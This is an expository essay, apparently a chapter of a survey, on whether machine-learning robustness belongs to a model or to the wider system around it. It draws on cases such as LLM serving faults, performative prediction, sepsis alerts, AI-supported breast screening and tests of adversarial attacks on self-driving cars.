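One of their illustrations is a standard model of an epidemic. Suppose that, early on, each carrier of one disease infects 0.2 people a day and stays infectious for 10 days on average. For a second disease, the figures are 0.3 people a day and 5 days. The early growth rate is the infection rate minus the recovery rate, or 0.2 − 1/10 for the first disease and 0.3 − 1/5 for the second. Both come to 0.1, or about 10% a day, so the early case counts fit either set of figures equally well. But the model predicts that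 about 15% of the population will be infectious at the peak of the first epidemic and about 6% at the peak of the second.

Neural networks behave similarly. The researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the examples. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs from ImageNet-C, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 24 times as large, even though every copy reflected the same developer choices.

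Later results suggest the same. The breast-cancer detectors that Miller and colleagues tested performed equally well at familiar hospitals but very differently at a new one, and the 2026 study of vision-language models found smaller differences of the same kind.

This evidence only partly supports the system view. It shows that a developer has to test a model under the conditions of its intended use, because the usual score cannot rank the candidates. But the differences are inside the models, and a developer who runs such tests can respond by choosing or training a better model.

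### The same network with old measurements

The delivery robot from the previous section is a clearer case because its network does not change. The controller corrects half of the estimated distance at each step. When measurements are fresh, the certificate on the network's error e guarantees that the robot stays within 0.2 metres of the corridor's centre line in the long run.

Suppose that a software update now sends the camera images through a queue, and each estimate reaches the controller three steps late. The robot then follows

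x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.5(x(t−3) + e(t−3)).

Suppose the network is perfect, so that e is always zero. The robot has been standing one metre to the right of the line when it starts to move. It reaches the line after two steps, but the controller is still using images taken a metre to the right, so it keeps steering left. The robot swings to 1.25 metres left of the line, then to 1.5 metres right at step 12 and 1.78 metres left at step 19. Each swing is about a fifth larger than the last, and the swings keep growing until the robot hits a wall.

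The gain is the share of the measured distance that the controller corrects at each step, here 0.5. For a delay of d steps, the robot settles only if the gain stays below

2cos(dπ/(2d+1)).

A robot's control loop becomes unstable when its gain exceeds a limit, the value at which swings neither grow nor shrink. The limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, about 0.62 with two steps and about 0.45 with three. A robot whose gain is between about 0.45 and 0.62 is therefore stable at a delay of two steps and unstable at three, and its network's test score does not show the difference.

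Every part still does its job. The network correctly estimates where the robot was when the camera took the picture, the queue delivers every image in order, and the controller corrects half of what it receives. The certificate is still true, but it is about a distance that is three steps out of date. In Leveson's terms, the steering command comes too late.

Retraining the network would not help, but an engineer could remove the queue, reduce the gain, or have the controller estimate where the robot has moved since the picture was taken. Reducing the gain to 0.1 restores the long-run bound of 0.2 metres even with the delay, but the robot then closes a little under a fifth of the remaining distance at each step instead of half.

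### Identical weights on different servers

Language models are a large natural experiment on the same point. A trained language model is a file of weights that needs serving software to run. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software picks a token, usually at random from the most likely ones, and repeats the process. It also spreads the work over many chips and decides which server handles each request.

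Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three faults in this machinery made the answers of the company's Claude models worse in August and September 2025. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer documents. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change to how requests were shared out raised this to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of users of the company's coding tool, Claude Code, had at least one message misrouted in that period. Another fault put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions.

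The third fault involved two bugs. Some operations on the chips used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit, so they could give different answers about which token was the most probable, and the best token sometimes dropped out altogether. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove the cause and deleted the workaround, which had also been hiding a separate bug in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on how many requests the chip was handling together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

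The company's usual evaluations missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Unlike the lander's crash, the damage came mostly from component faults, in the serving software and the compiler. It supports the view that robustness depends on more than the model, but it is weaker evidence for Leveson's claim that accidents can happen when no component is broken.

A later case is closer to her claim. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from the spring of 2026 to three changes in the product around the model. Engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. They also added a prompt instruction that limited the length of replies, and broader evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test. The third change was meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but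 a bug deleted it at every later turn, so Claude kept working with little record of why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test missed the bug. Anthropic's API, which gives other developers direct access to the models, was unaffected.

Models with openly published weights allow a fairer comparison, since many companies run the same file. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that the firm Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by running a mathematics competition 32 times on each host. The median score was 93.3% on six hosts, 86.7% on Groq, 83.3% on Amazon and 80.0% on Microsoft's Azure. A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure's older serving software ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every request ran at "medium" instead of "high". After the fix, Azure also scored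 93.3%. One host scored only 36.7%, but it sells compressed versions of models and so probably did not run the same weights.

The gaps had not closed by the autumn of 2026. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covers 15 hosts and combines three tests into one score relative to a reference host. Thirteen hosts scored between 90% and 104% of the reference, and the other two scored 81% and 78%. Differences of a few points may be chance, since one of the tests has only 25 questions. Amazon, near the bottom in August 2025, now had the highest score, while Together AI had fallen from the leading group to second from last. The tests differ between the two dates, so these changes in rank are only suggestive.

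Customers often cannot find out which version of a model they are getting. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that only one of seven hosting companies disclosed how coarsely it rounds each model's weights to save memory. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) propose treating each host's version as a separate service, defined by the model's name, speed, input length limits, reliability and date. They run their own measuring service and did not test the quality of answers.

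Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, examined 705 failures that people running the open DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models on their own machines had reported on the models' official pages. Two researchers independently classified each failure. The largest group, 320 cases (45.4%, though the paper gives 45.7%), came from the environment and infrastructure, such as incompatible software versions or too little memory. Another 25.4% came from users' settings or mistakes in calling the software.

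Most of these failures were crashes, which people notice at once. Wrong or garbled output is closer to what robustness researchers usually study, and the pattern was similar there. Of 239 such cases, 69 came from the environment and 70 from settings and usage, together 58%.

The study shows that a user who gets nonsense from an open model should check the software and settings before blaming the weights. It does not show that models themselves are rarely at fault, because the researchers searched for reports with words such as "error" and "crash", and their list of causes has no entry for a model that learned the wrong thing. Someone who gets a plausible but false answer is also unlikely to file a bug report about it.

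Extra machinery can also cause failures. Dubey's *Seer fixes Seer* describes an outage in February 2026 at Sentry, which makes software for tracking errors. Its AI service used a language model through several of Google's European data centres, with reserved capacity in one. To avoid delays, a fallback rule temporarily stopped using any centre that returned six errors in a short time. Engineers had exempted reserved capacity from the rule in their American settings but forgot to do so in the European ones. When Google had a partial outage, the rule dropped the reserved centre, its traffic overloaded the others, and within minutes the rule had dropped them all. Between 80% and 90% of requests to one part of the service failed, although most calls to the reserved centre had been succeeding. The problem would have been much smaller without the fallback.

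### Whether safety questions need a context

Narayanan and Kapoor go further than these engineers, arguing in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, questions about a model's safety are meaningless without a specified context of use. For example, a model cannot determine whether the essay a student requests is homework.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about disinformation. A model that refused to write anything false could still help a propagandist, who might ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading frame separately. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones did. They also point out that misuse is easier to spot in an account's whole history than in a single request.

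The same reasoning applies to robustness. A loss of two percentage points in accuracy may not matter in software that sorts holiday photographs but may be unacceptable in cancer screening. Freiesleben and Grote's four-part scheme already requires an assessor to state a range of conditions and a tolerance, both of which depend on how the system is used.

The usual objection is that the argument goes too far. O'Keefe argues in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that even if a safety question depends on context, the best fix may still be in the model. Regulators certify an aircraft's design before they know which routes an airline will fly, because some faults would be dangerous on any route. Similarly, a language model that invents drug doses is a poor basis for any medical product. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this objection, since they think studying models makes sense when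 the harm comes from people relying on flawed legal or medical advice.

Some concerns are also hard to tie to one context. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system in the setting where people will use it, with work on the most advanced AI models, which examines abilities such as evading human control. That ability could matter in many products, so it makes sense to test for it before release. But whether a model could use it depends on the tools and access that each product provides.

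The hosting tests weaken the objection somewhat, because they show that a model's own score also depends on how the model is hosted. An assessor who tests a model before release therefore has to record the serving software and settings, and test again when a customer changes them.

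## The view that robustness also depends on people and surroundings

The phone in San Antonio reported the driver's position to within two metres, but the system still failed because of what people did with the report. Some researchers therefore define the system more broadly than engineers usually do, to include the people who act on its output, the institutions that set those people's rules and workloads, and the parts of the world that the system changes. Most research on robustness leaves these out. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) summarised 380 papers and named the absence of human-centred work as a gap.

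### Judging a tool apart from its setting

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue for the wider boundary in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They write about fairness, but they start from the general point that performance is a property of a whole system, and a technical tool is only part of one. Their main example is a model that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. The model produces a score, but the defendant cares whether the judge orders release, bail or detention.

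Suppose the tool recommends detention for 20% of defendants in each of two groups. If judges overrule half of these recommendations in the first group and a tenth in the second, and detain nobody else, they detain 10% of the first group and 18% of the second. The court then treats the groups unequally even though the tool treats them equally. Selbst and colleagues call the mistake of leaving the judge out of the analysis the framing trap.

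Moving a tool can also separate it from things it relied on. Selbst and colleagues describe French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa because their designers had not considered how villages might share a generator or how people would pay for electricity. Methods for adapting a model to a new place treat the move as a change in the inputs and labels. A benchmark such as WILDS can include slides from an unfamiliar hospital but can't reproduce that hospital's staff shortages.

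A new tool also changes the people around it. When two hospitals installed CT scanners, the machines became part of an existing struggle between radiologists and technicians over who could run them and interpret the results. Judges may defer to a risk score because it looks rigorous, or resist it, and their reactions may change after years of seeing scores every day.

This argument is stronger for fairness than for robustness. People dispute what fairness means, and the answer depends on the setting, whereas a model's accuracy on snowy photographs means much the same thing everywhere. Such a score is still meaningful on the wider view, but an assessor can't infer a good outcome from it without knowing what people do with the output.

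Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, sort the threats to a model's reliability by when they arise. During development, researchers may use the same data to choose a model and to measure it, which inflates its score. At deployment, conditions may have changed, as when new variants of COVID-19 made some early symptoms less useful for prediction. The last group arises as an organisation adapts to the model. Its staff usually have evidence and opinions of their own, and must decide how much weight to give the model.

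How a doctor combines their own judgment with a model's can matter as much as the model. Suppose that a doctor and a model each detect 80 of 100 cancers, and that their misses are unrelated. With the same model, the doctor finds 96 cancers by investigating whenever either of them flags a possible cancer, but 64 by investigating only when both do. The first rule also produces more false alarms, so neither rule is always right.

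Grote and colleagues also discuss computational reliabilism, a theory of when people are justified in trusting a model. Its conditions are formal testing, robustness checks, a record of successful use and the trust of relevant experts. They object that the last two conditions depend on a field having settled standards, which the introduction of a model often disrupts. Courts, for instance, still disagree about how much a judge should rely on a risk score.

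### Predictions that change what they predict

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's outputs change the conditions or data it later meets. Economists worried about such loops long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast an economy reliably, because people would react to any sufficiently authoritative forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two modern examples. A video service that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts a quiet road sends drivers there, which makes the road busy.

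Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought this idea into machine learning in 2020. They replaced the fixed data distribution of ordinary theory with a distribution D(θ) that depends on the deployed model's parameters θ. Deploying the model therefore shifts the distribution, and retraining on the new data produces a new model that shifts it again when deployed.

For example, suppose that a town publishes a forecast of attendance at its weekly market, in hundreds of people. A higher forecast attracts more stalls and so more visitors, and average attendance is 10 plus half the published forecast. The town starts with a forecast of 0 and retrains after each market, using enough data to learn the current average. Its next forecast is then

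θ(k+1) = 10 + 0.5θ(k).

The forecasts are 0, 10, 15, 17.5 and so on, with the distance from 20 halving each time. They settle at 20 because a forecast of 20 produces an average attendance of 10 + 10 = 20.

If attendance rose by 1.2 for each unit increase in the forecast, repeated retraining would give forecasts of 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and they would keep growing. In a real town, something such as a lack of space would eventually stop the growth. If attendance instead fell by 0.5 for each unit increase, as when a forecast of a large crowd puts people off, the forecasts would swing between high and low but settle near 6.7. If it fell by 1.2, the swings would grow, like those of the delivery robot with old measurements.

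Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for retraining to settle:

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how sensitive the data are to the model. If two models' parameters differ by one unit, the data distributions they produce are at most ε apart, measured by the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. The constant γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change, and β is an upper limit on how quickly the slope of the loss changes when either the parameters or the data change.

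If the condition holds, retraining converges on a single stable model, and after k rounds the remaining distance is at most (εβ/γ)^k times the starting distance. For the market forecast with squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal and ε is 0.5, so the bound halves each round. After three rounds it is an eighth of the starting distance of 20, or 2.5, which is exactly the distance between the forecast of 17.5 and the stable forecast of 20. The theorem requires a loss with a single, well-curved minimum, which neural networks generally lack. It also assumes that only deployment changes the data.

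A stable model need not be a good one. Suppose the variance of attendance also depends on the forecast, and equals it. At the stable forecast of 20, the average squared error is 20. A forecast of 18 would produce an average attendance of 19, so the average squared error would be 19, with 1 from missing the average and 18 from the variance. Retraining would still move the forecast from 18 back towards 20. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces never give a reason to change it.

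Retraining can even make a successful system worse. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then help them. Suppose that a model flags 100 students, of whom 60 would have dropped out, and the school's help keeps 30 of those 60 enrolled. In the records, 70 of the 100 graduated. If a developer retrains the model on these records without accounting for the help, the model will rate such students as lower risk, and the school may stop helping them.

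Records can also mislead in the other direction. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes research in which a model's false positive rate rose after it was retrained on cases it had already scored, because people had relied too much on its predictions. That might happen in a hospital if doctors recorded a diagnosis because the model had suggested it.

A prediction that nobody sees or acts on changes nothing, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) goes too far in claiming that such effects occur whenever a prediction concerns people. The practical question is how large the effect is.

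### A measured loop in house prices

*Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2023) measures a feedback loop in the US housing market. The property website Zillow publishes automatic estimates, called Zestimates, of the value of 104 million homes. Sellers look at the Zestimate when they set an asking price. Zillow then uses asking and sale prices to update its estimates for the same home and similar homes nearby, so an error in one estimate could spread through a neighbourhood.

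A simple comparison of estimates and prices could not show this, because a good kitchen raises both. The researchers instead used three changes Zillow made to its algorithm in 2019, which suddenly moved the estimates of most homes for reasons that had little to do with what buyers wanted that week. In data from Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh, they found that a 1% higher estimate before listing raised the asking price by 0.733%. With the asking price held fixed, a 1% higher estimate after listing raised the sale price by only 0.081%.

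An estimate that is 10% too high therefore adds about 7.3% to the asking price. Even if the next estimate rose by that full amount, the error would shrink to 5.4% at the following listing and 3.9% at the one after. Zillow also averages the prices of several homes, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Errors faded quickly in simulations based on the measured effects.

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in real prices. The March 2020 declaration of a national emergency pushed prices above their expected level in some local markets and below it in others. These gaps closed within a few months, whereas they would have lasted or grown if the loop sustained errors.

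The result is some evidence against the worry that every feedback loop amplifies mistakes. In this market, people made the system more robust, because sellers only partly followed the estimate and buyers mostly ignored it once they knew the asking price. A hospital or a bank cannot infer the strength of its own feedback loop from this result.

### A sepsis alarm and an eye test

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Hundreds of hospitals used a sepsis prediction model from Epic, a US company that makes hospital records software. In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues published an independent evaluation of the model in JAMA Internal Medicine. It covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them.

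Epic had reported an area under the curve between 0.76 and 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63. This measure is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At the alert level the researchers tested, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%, but caught only 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709. About one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

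The doctors' existing practice further reduced the model's value. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time, so the alerts could have improved treatment for about 7% of patients with sepsis. Testing the model alone could not produce this figure, which depends on how quickly hospital staff recognise sepsis without the alerts.

Epic disputed the findings, but the news site STAT reported in 2022 that the company had revised the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The case also supports the view that robustness depends on the model, because a score of 0.63 is poor no matter where the alerts are sent, and the main fix was to retrain the model.

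Google's model for diabetic eye disease is a clearer case of a tool that did not fit its setting. In a 2020 field study, Beede, Baylor and colleagues at Google reported that it rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs (21%) as ungradable in its first six months at 11 Thai clinics. Many clinics could not darken the room where nurses took the photographs, and slow internet connections slowed the queue.

Rejecting poor images was a safeguard, since a wrong "all clear" could lead to a patient losing their sight. But the rule sent patients with rejected images to a specialist elsewhere, and some would have had to travel a long way and miss work. A fallback that hands a case to a person, such as a clinic's referral or a robotaxi's call to a remote operator, works only if someone can take the case without unreasonable difficulty for the people involved.

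The project continued, and in 2022 Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported in The Lancet Digital Health on 7,651 patients the system had screened at Thai primary care sites. It caught 91.4% of cases that needed referral, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists, with about the same false alarm rate. The study showed that the same general approach could work, so the earlier failure was evidence only against one way of fitting the model into clinics.

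### Testing AI and radiologists as one workflow

The best evidence on an AI system and its users together comes from breast screening in Sweden. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, but many countries have too few radiologists. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a trial in which a commercial AI product determined how many radiologists would read each examination and helped them read it.

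The product gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologist first read the images without the marks. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. Examinations that the software could not process went to standard reading.

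*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial that enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the group with standard double reading. Radiologists in the AI group did 44.2% fewer readings. They called back 772 women who turned out not to have cancer, compared with 765 in the other group.

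Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added two years of follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

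Most of the difference in sensitivity came from extra cancers found at screening. The rates work out to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could be chance. In total, doctors diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although random allocation should have given the groups similar numbers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared later, and some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives earlier detection as the main explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

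### Whether so wide a boundary can be tested

Including people and institutions within a system's boundary seems to make robustness untestable. An assessor can't list everything that affects a court or a clinic, let alone vary each factor in turn, and a supplier can blame any failure on something outside the test. Selbst and colleagues admit that designing for every social circumstance is impossible, and that including the whole network would remove the benefit of simplifying. They propose drawing the boundary around at least one technical and one social element and stating which parts it includes.

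The Swedish trial did this. Its boundary included the software, the radiologists, the rules that divided work between them and the fallback to standard reading. Its claim also had the four parts that Freiesleben and Grote require. The target was the rate of interval cancers, the change was the switch from standard double reading to the AI workflow, and the range was women aged 40 to 80 who attended four Swedish sites. The tolerance was at most 20% more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower than with standard double reading, and the upper end of its uncertainty range was 18% higher, which is within the limit.

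Radiologists' reactions to the risk score affected the cancer counts whether they deferred to the score or disagreed with it, so the researchers did not need a theory of those reactions. A computer allocated each examination at random after a radiographer had taken the images, so the two groups had the same equipment, the same staff taking images and a similar mix of women. The researchers also analysed each woman in her allocated group regardless of how radiologists had read her images. An examination that the software failed to process still counted as part of the AI workflow, so the results included the software's failures.

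They also limited the risk of testing on real patients. After about 80,000 women had enrolled, they checked whether the AI group's detection rate was above a minimum of 3 cancers per 1,000. It was 6.1, against 5.1 in the other group, and the trial continued.

This answers the objection for one workflow in one range of conditions. All the images came from one make of machine, and 16 radiologists at a single unit read them. A hospital that changes the software's settings may also change how its staff respond. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used data from an experiment with judges to simulate how a tool's accuracy, and the share of cases in which it recommends action, could alter the judges' responses and so the measured benefit. In Sweden, radiologists saw marks on about 30% of examinations, and nobody tested whether they would have been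 as attentive to the marks if 60% of examinations had them.

Results from other countries make it less likely that the benefit was limited to one Swedish unit. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark's national programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and radiologists called back about the same share of women in both groups. Neither study assigned women at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

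Effects that develop over time are harder to test. Enrolment in the Swedish trial lasted 20 months, and the final results came out more than three years after enrolment ended. If radiologists slowly lose the skill of reading without help, or start to trust a low score too readily, the effect might take longer than that to appear.

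## Do tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole?

Few developers can test a whole system in use, as the Swedish screening trial did. Most test each part instead and assume that the results carry over to the whole. But experiments show that a part can fail its test without harming the system, and that a system can fail even when every part has passed.

### A fooled detector in a car that still stops

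Researchers who study attacks on self-driving cars often print a pattern on a stop sign that makes a detector, the network that finds objects in camera images, miss the sign. They usually report the share of images in which this works. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked whether such attacks would make a car run the sign.

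They tested five pairings of three published attacks with four detectors. They filmed full-size altered signs with a phone from 45 metres to 4 metres away, divided the approach into nine bands, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each band. They then simulated a car that detected the sign at random, at the measured rates, while the rest of its software worked normally. That software included a tracker (which follows an object from one image to the next), a planner from the Chinese company Baidu, and programs that steer and brake. They made ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

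The most successful attack made its detector miss the sign 71.2% of the time, and the average over the five pairings was about 45%. Yet at speeds where the car reliably stopped for an ordinary sign, it never ran an altered one.

The car can cope with missed detections because it does not react to single images. A tracker drops an object only after the detector has missed it several times in a row (five in the open driving system Autoware). The car also doesn't need to detect the sign until it has to brake, about 15 metres before the line at 30 miles per hour. The table gives the share of images in which two of the detectors found the sign.

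| Distance to the sign | YOLO v3, ordinary sign | YOLO v3, altered sign | YOLO v2, ordinary sign | YOLO v2, altered sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 93.7% | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 100% | 100% | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 100% | 90.4% | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 80.1% | 38.2% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–30 m | 11.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30–45 m | 0–6.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

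Just outside braking distance, between 15 and 20 metres, YOLO v3 still found the altered sign in 90.4% of images. It missed the sign in the other 9.6%, so if misses are independent, the chance that it misses the sign in five given images in a row is 0.096⁵, or about 8 in a million.

The table also shows that the 71.2%, an average for YOLO v2 over all nine distance bands, overstates the attack's success. Five of those bands are more than 20 metres away, where YOLO v2 could not find an ordinary sign either, so the attack scored about 100% there without having any effect. In the bands that matter for stopping, which Wang and colleagues put between 5 and 20 metres for this detector, the attack succeeded 33.1% of the time. Much of the gap between the detector's score and the car's behaviour therefore came from a poorly chosen score.

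The result for the car is also somewhat doubtful, because misses are probably not independent. Cameras take images a fraction of a second apart, so an angle or a patch of glare that hides the sign in one image is likely to hide it in the next. If a miss is followed by another 80% of the time, the chance of five in a row is 0.096 × 0.8⁴, or about 4%, which is nearly 5,000 times higher than if misses were independent. The simulation did not model this dependence, because it dropped detections at random at a fixed rate within each band. It also had only ten runs per speed. A car that ran the sign one time in ten would still get through 30 runs without a violation about 4% of the time.

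### Brakes, speed and pedestrians

Wang and colleagues also tested one of the published attacks at 35 miles per hour, keeping the detector the same while varying the tracker's rules and the strength of the brakes. When the car braked at 6 metres per second squared, it never ran the sign. When it braked at 3.4, it ran the sign in 20% of runs with Baidu's tracker settings and in 50% with Autoware's. Stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate, which gives about 20 metres for the harder braking and 36 for the gentler. A car that brakes gently therefore has to detect the sign from farther away, where the attack pattern works better.

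The car still stopped at stop signs because the published attacks had little effect at the distances where it decides to brake, but this finding does not extend to every object. Other researchers had published a T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from a detector. In simulated runs with three detectors at the same three speeds, the car hit the wearer 47% of the time on average, and the rate ranged from 0 to 100% depending on the detector and the speed.

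The researchers then redesigned the stop-sign attacks around the whole pipeline instead of the detector alone, and violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average. One redesigned sign fooled its detector in 62.3% of images. The car never ran that sign at 25 miles per hour, but it did so in 80% of runs at 30 and in every run at 35. Predicting whether the car will stop therefore requires knowing its speed, its braking distance and the tracker's rules as well as the detector's score.

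### Tests on whole vehicles

For a long time, most researchers did not check whether their results for a component held for the whole system. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 53 papers on attacks and defences for AI in self-driving cars, most of them from 2017 to 2021. Some papers covered several targets, which gave 63 entries. In 47 of these (74.6%), the researchers tested only the component, and in the other 16 they ran some kind of test of the whole system. For camera-based object detection, the most studied component, 7.4% of entries included a whole-system test. All the drone attacks in a similar survey had such a test, as did 94% of attacks on speech recognition. Cost explains part of the difference, since a self-driving test vehicle can cost about $250,000.

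Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, later looked for studies that trace a model's error to a vehicle failure. They selected 21 papers from 1,125 candidates. They also screened for relevance and quality, so the ratio is only a rough sign of how rare such studies are.

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three complete, unmodified driving programs from a public competition by placing altered images in a driving simulator. Some images caused a program's model to give a wrong steering command, but the car did not carry it out. In two of the programs, a rule compares the direction of the model's predicted path with the direction of the next point on the satellite-navigation route. If they differ too much, the car steers towards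 the route point instead.

Images designed to make the car stop often worked on several programs, while images designed to make it swerve had to get past each program's own controller and rules. An unnecessary stop in traffic is still a hazard. Other researchers had found that the rules themselves sometimes cause driving errors when nobody is attacking the car.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether altered signs could fool real cars. They borrowed or rented four recent models from popular brands and drove them past stop signs and speed limit signs altered to escape detection. They designed the alterations using publicly available detectors because car makers do not publish their software. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an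 average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for attacks on detectors other than the ones used to design them.

The other two combinations, both tested on the same car's stop-sign function, worked every time, though the original papers reported success rates below 50% and below 20% for those attacks. The researchers tested each combination only three times, driving at 5 miles per hour on a sunny rooftop car park. The test shows that published rates are a poor guide to how well an attack works on a particular car, but it cannot establish how safe these cars are at normal speeds.

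The researchers suggest that the cars' memory explains part of the low rate. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign correctly. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign at all ten only about 35% of the time.

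The same memory makes false signs more dangerous. If a fake sign has a 10% chance of fooling the detector at each of ten moments, the car has a 65% chance of registering it at least once, and will then keep it in memory. Adding memory to protect against missed signs therefore reduces protection against false ones, and testing the detector alone does not reveal this.

However, memory does not explain these particular results very well. The car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and both successful attacks were on a car with memory. A simpler explanation is that patterns designed for public detectors often don't work on a manufacturer's own detector. This is a property of the model, so a test of the model would have shown it if the manufacturer had allowed one.

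Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, tested attacks on two small research vehicles with a much simpler design. One camera feeds one network, and a controller turns the network's output into steering. Altered images and false lane lines projected onto the floor both affected the steering. These vehicles travel at walking pace and have no second kind of sensor to check the camera against. The contrast with the larger systems is consistent with the idea that trackers, route checks and memory provide much of the protection, but the vehicles differ in too many ways to prove it.

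### Parts that pass while the system fails

Trackers and route checks make a system more tolerant than its detector. In other systems, problems start in the connections between parts. Paul and Nandy collected 150 incidents, including the nine days of poor answers that followed a change to one company's document index. Of these, 97 came from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies that reported them anonymously. All involved systems that join several AI components, typically a program that finds relevant documents, a language model that writes an answer from them, and tools that the model can call.

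In a second system of this kind, the fault went unnoticed for eleven days. Such systems represent each text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and look for documents whose numbers resemble those of the question. After a rebuild of the index changed how the software scaled these lists, about 40% of the documents the system retrieved were irrelevant, and the F1 score of its answers fell from 0.82 to 0.59. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and drops when answers omit correct material or include wrong material.

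An example shows how scaling can do this. Suppose the software represents a question as (1, 0), a relevant document as (0.8, 0.6) and an irrelevant one as (0.6, 0.8). It scores a document by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, so the relevant document scores 0.8 and the irrelevant one 0.6. If a rebuild doubles the irrelevant document's numbers to (1.2, 1.6), its score rises to 1.2 and it ranks first. The search still returns documents on time, and the language model still writes fluent answers from the documents it receives.

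Every automatic health check passed during those eleven days, because the checks measured only speed, errors and whether each part was running, not whether the index returned the right documents. Testing it with a list of questions whose best documents were known would probably have exposed the fault within minutes. But such a test also runs the software that encodes the questions, so it tests two parts of the system together rather than the index alone.

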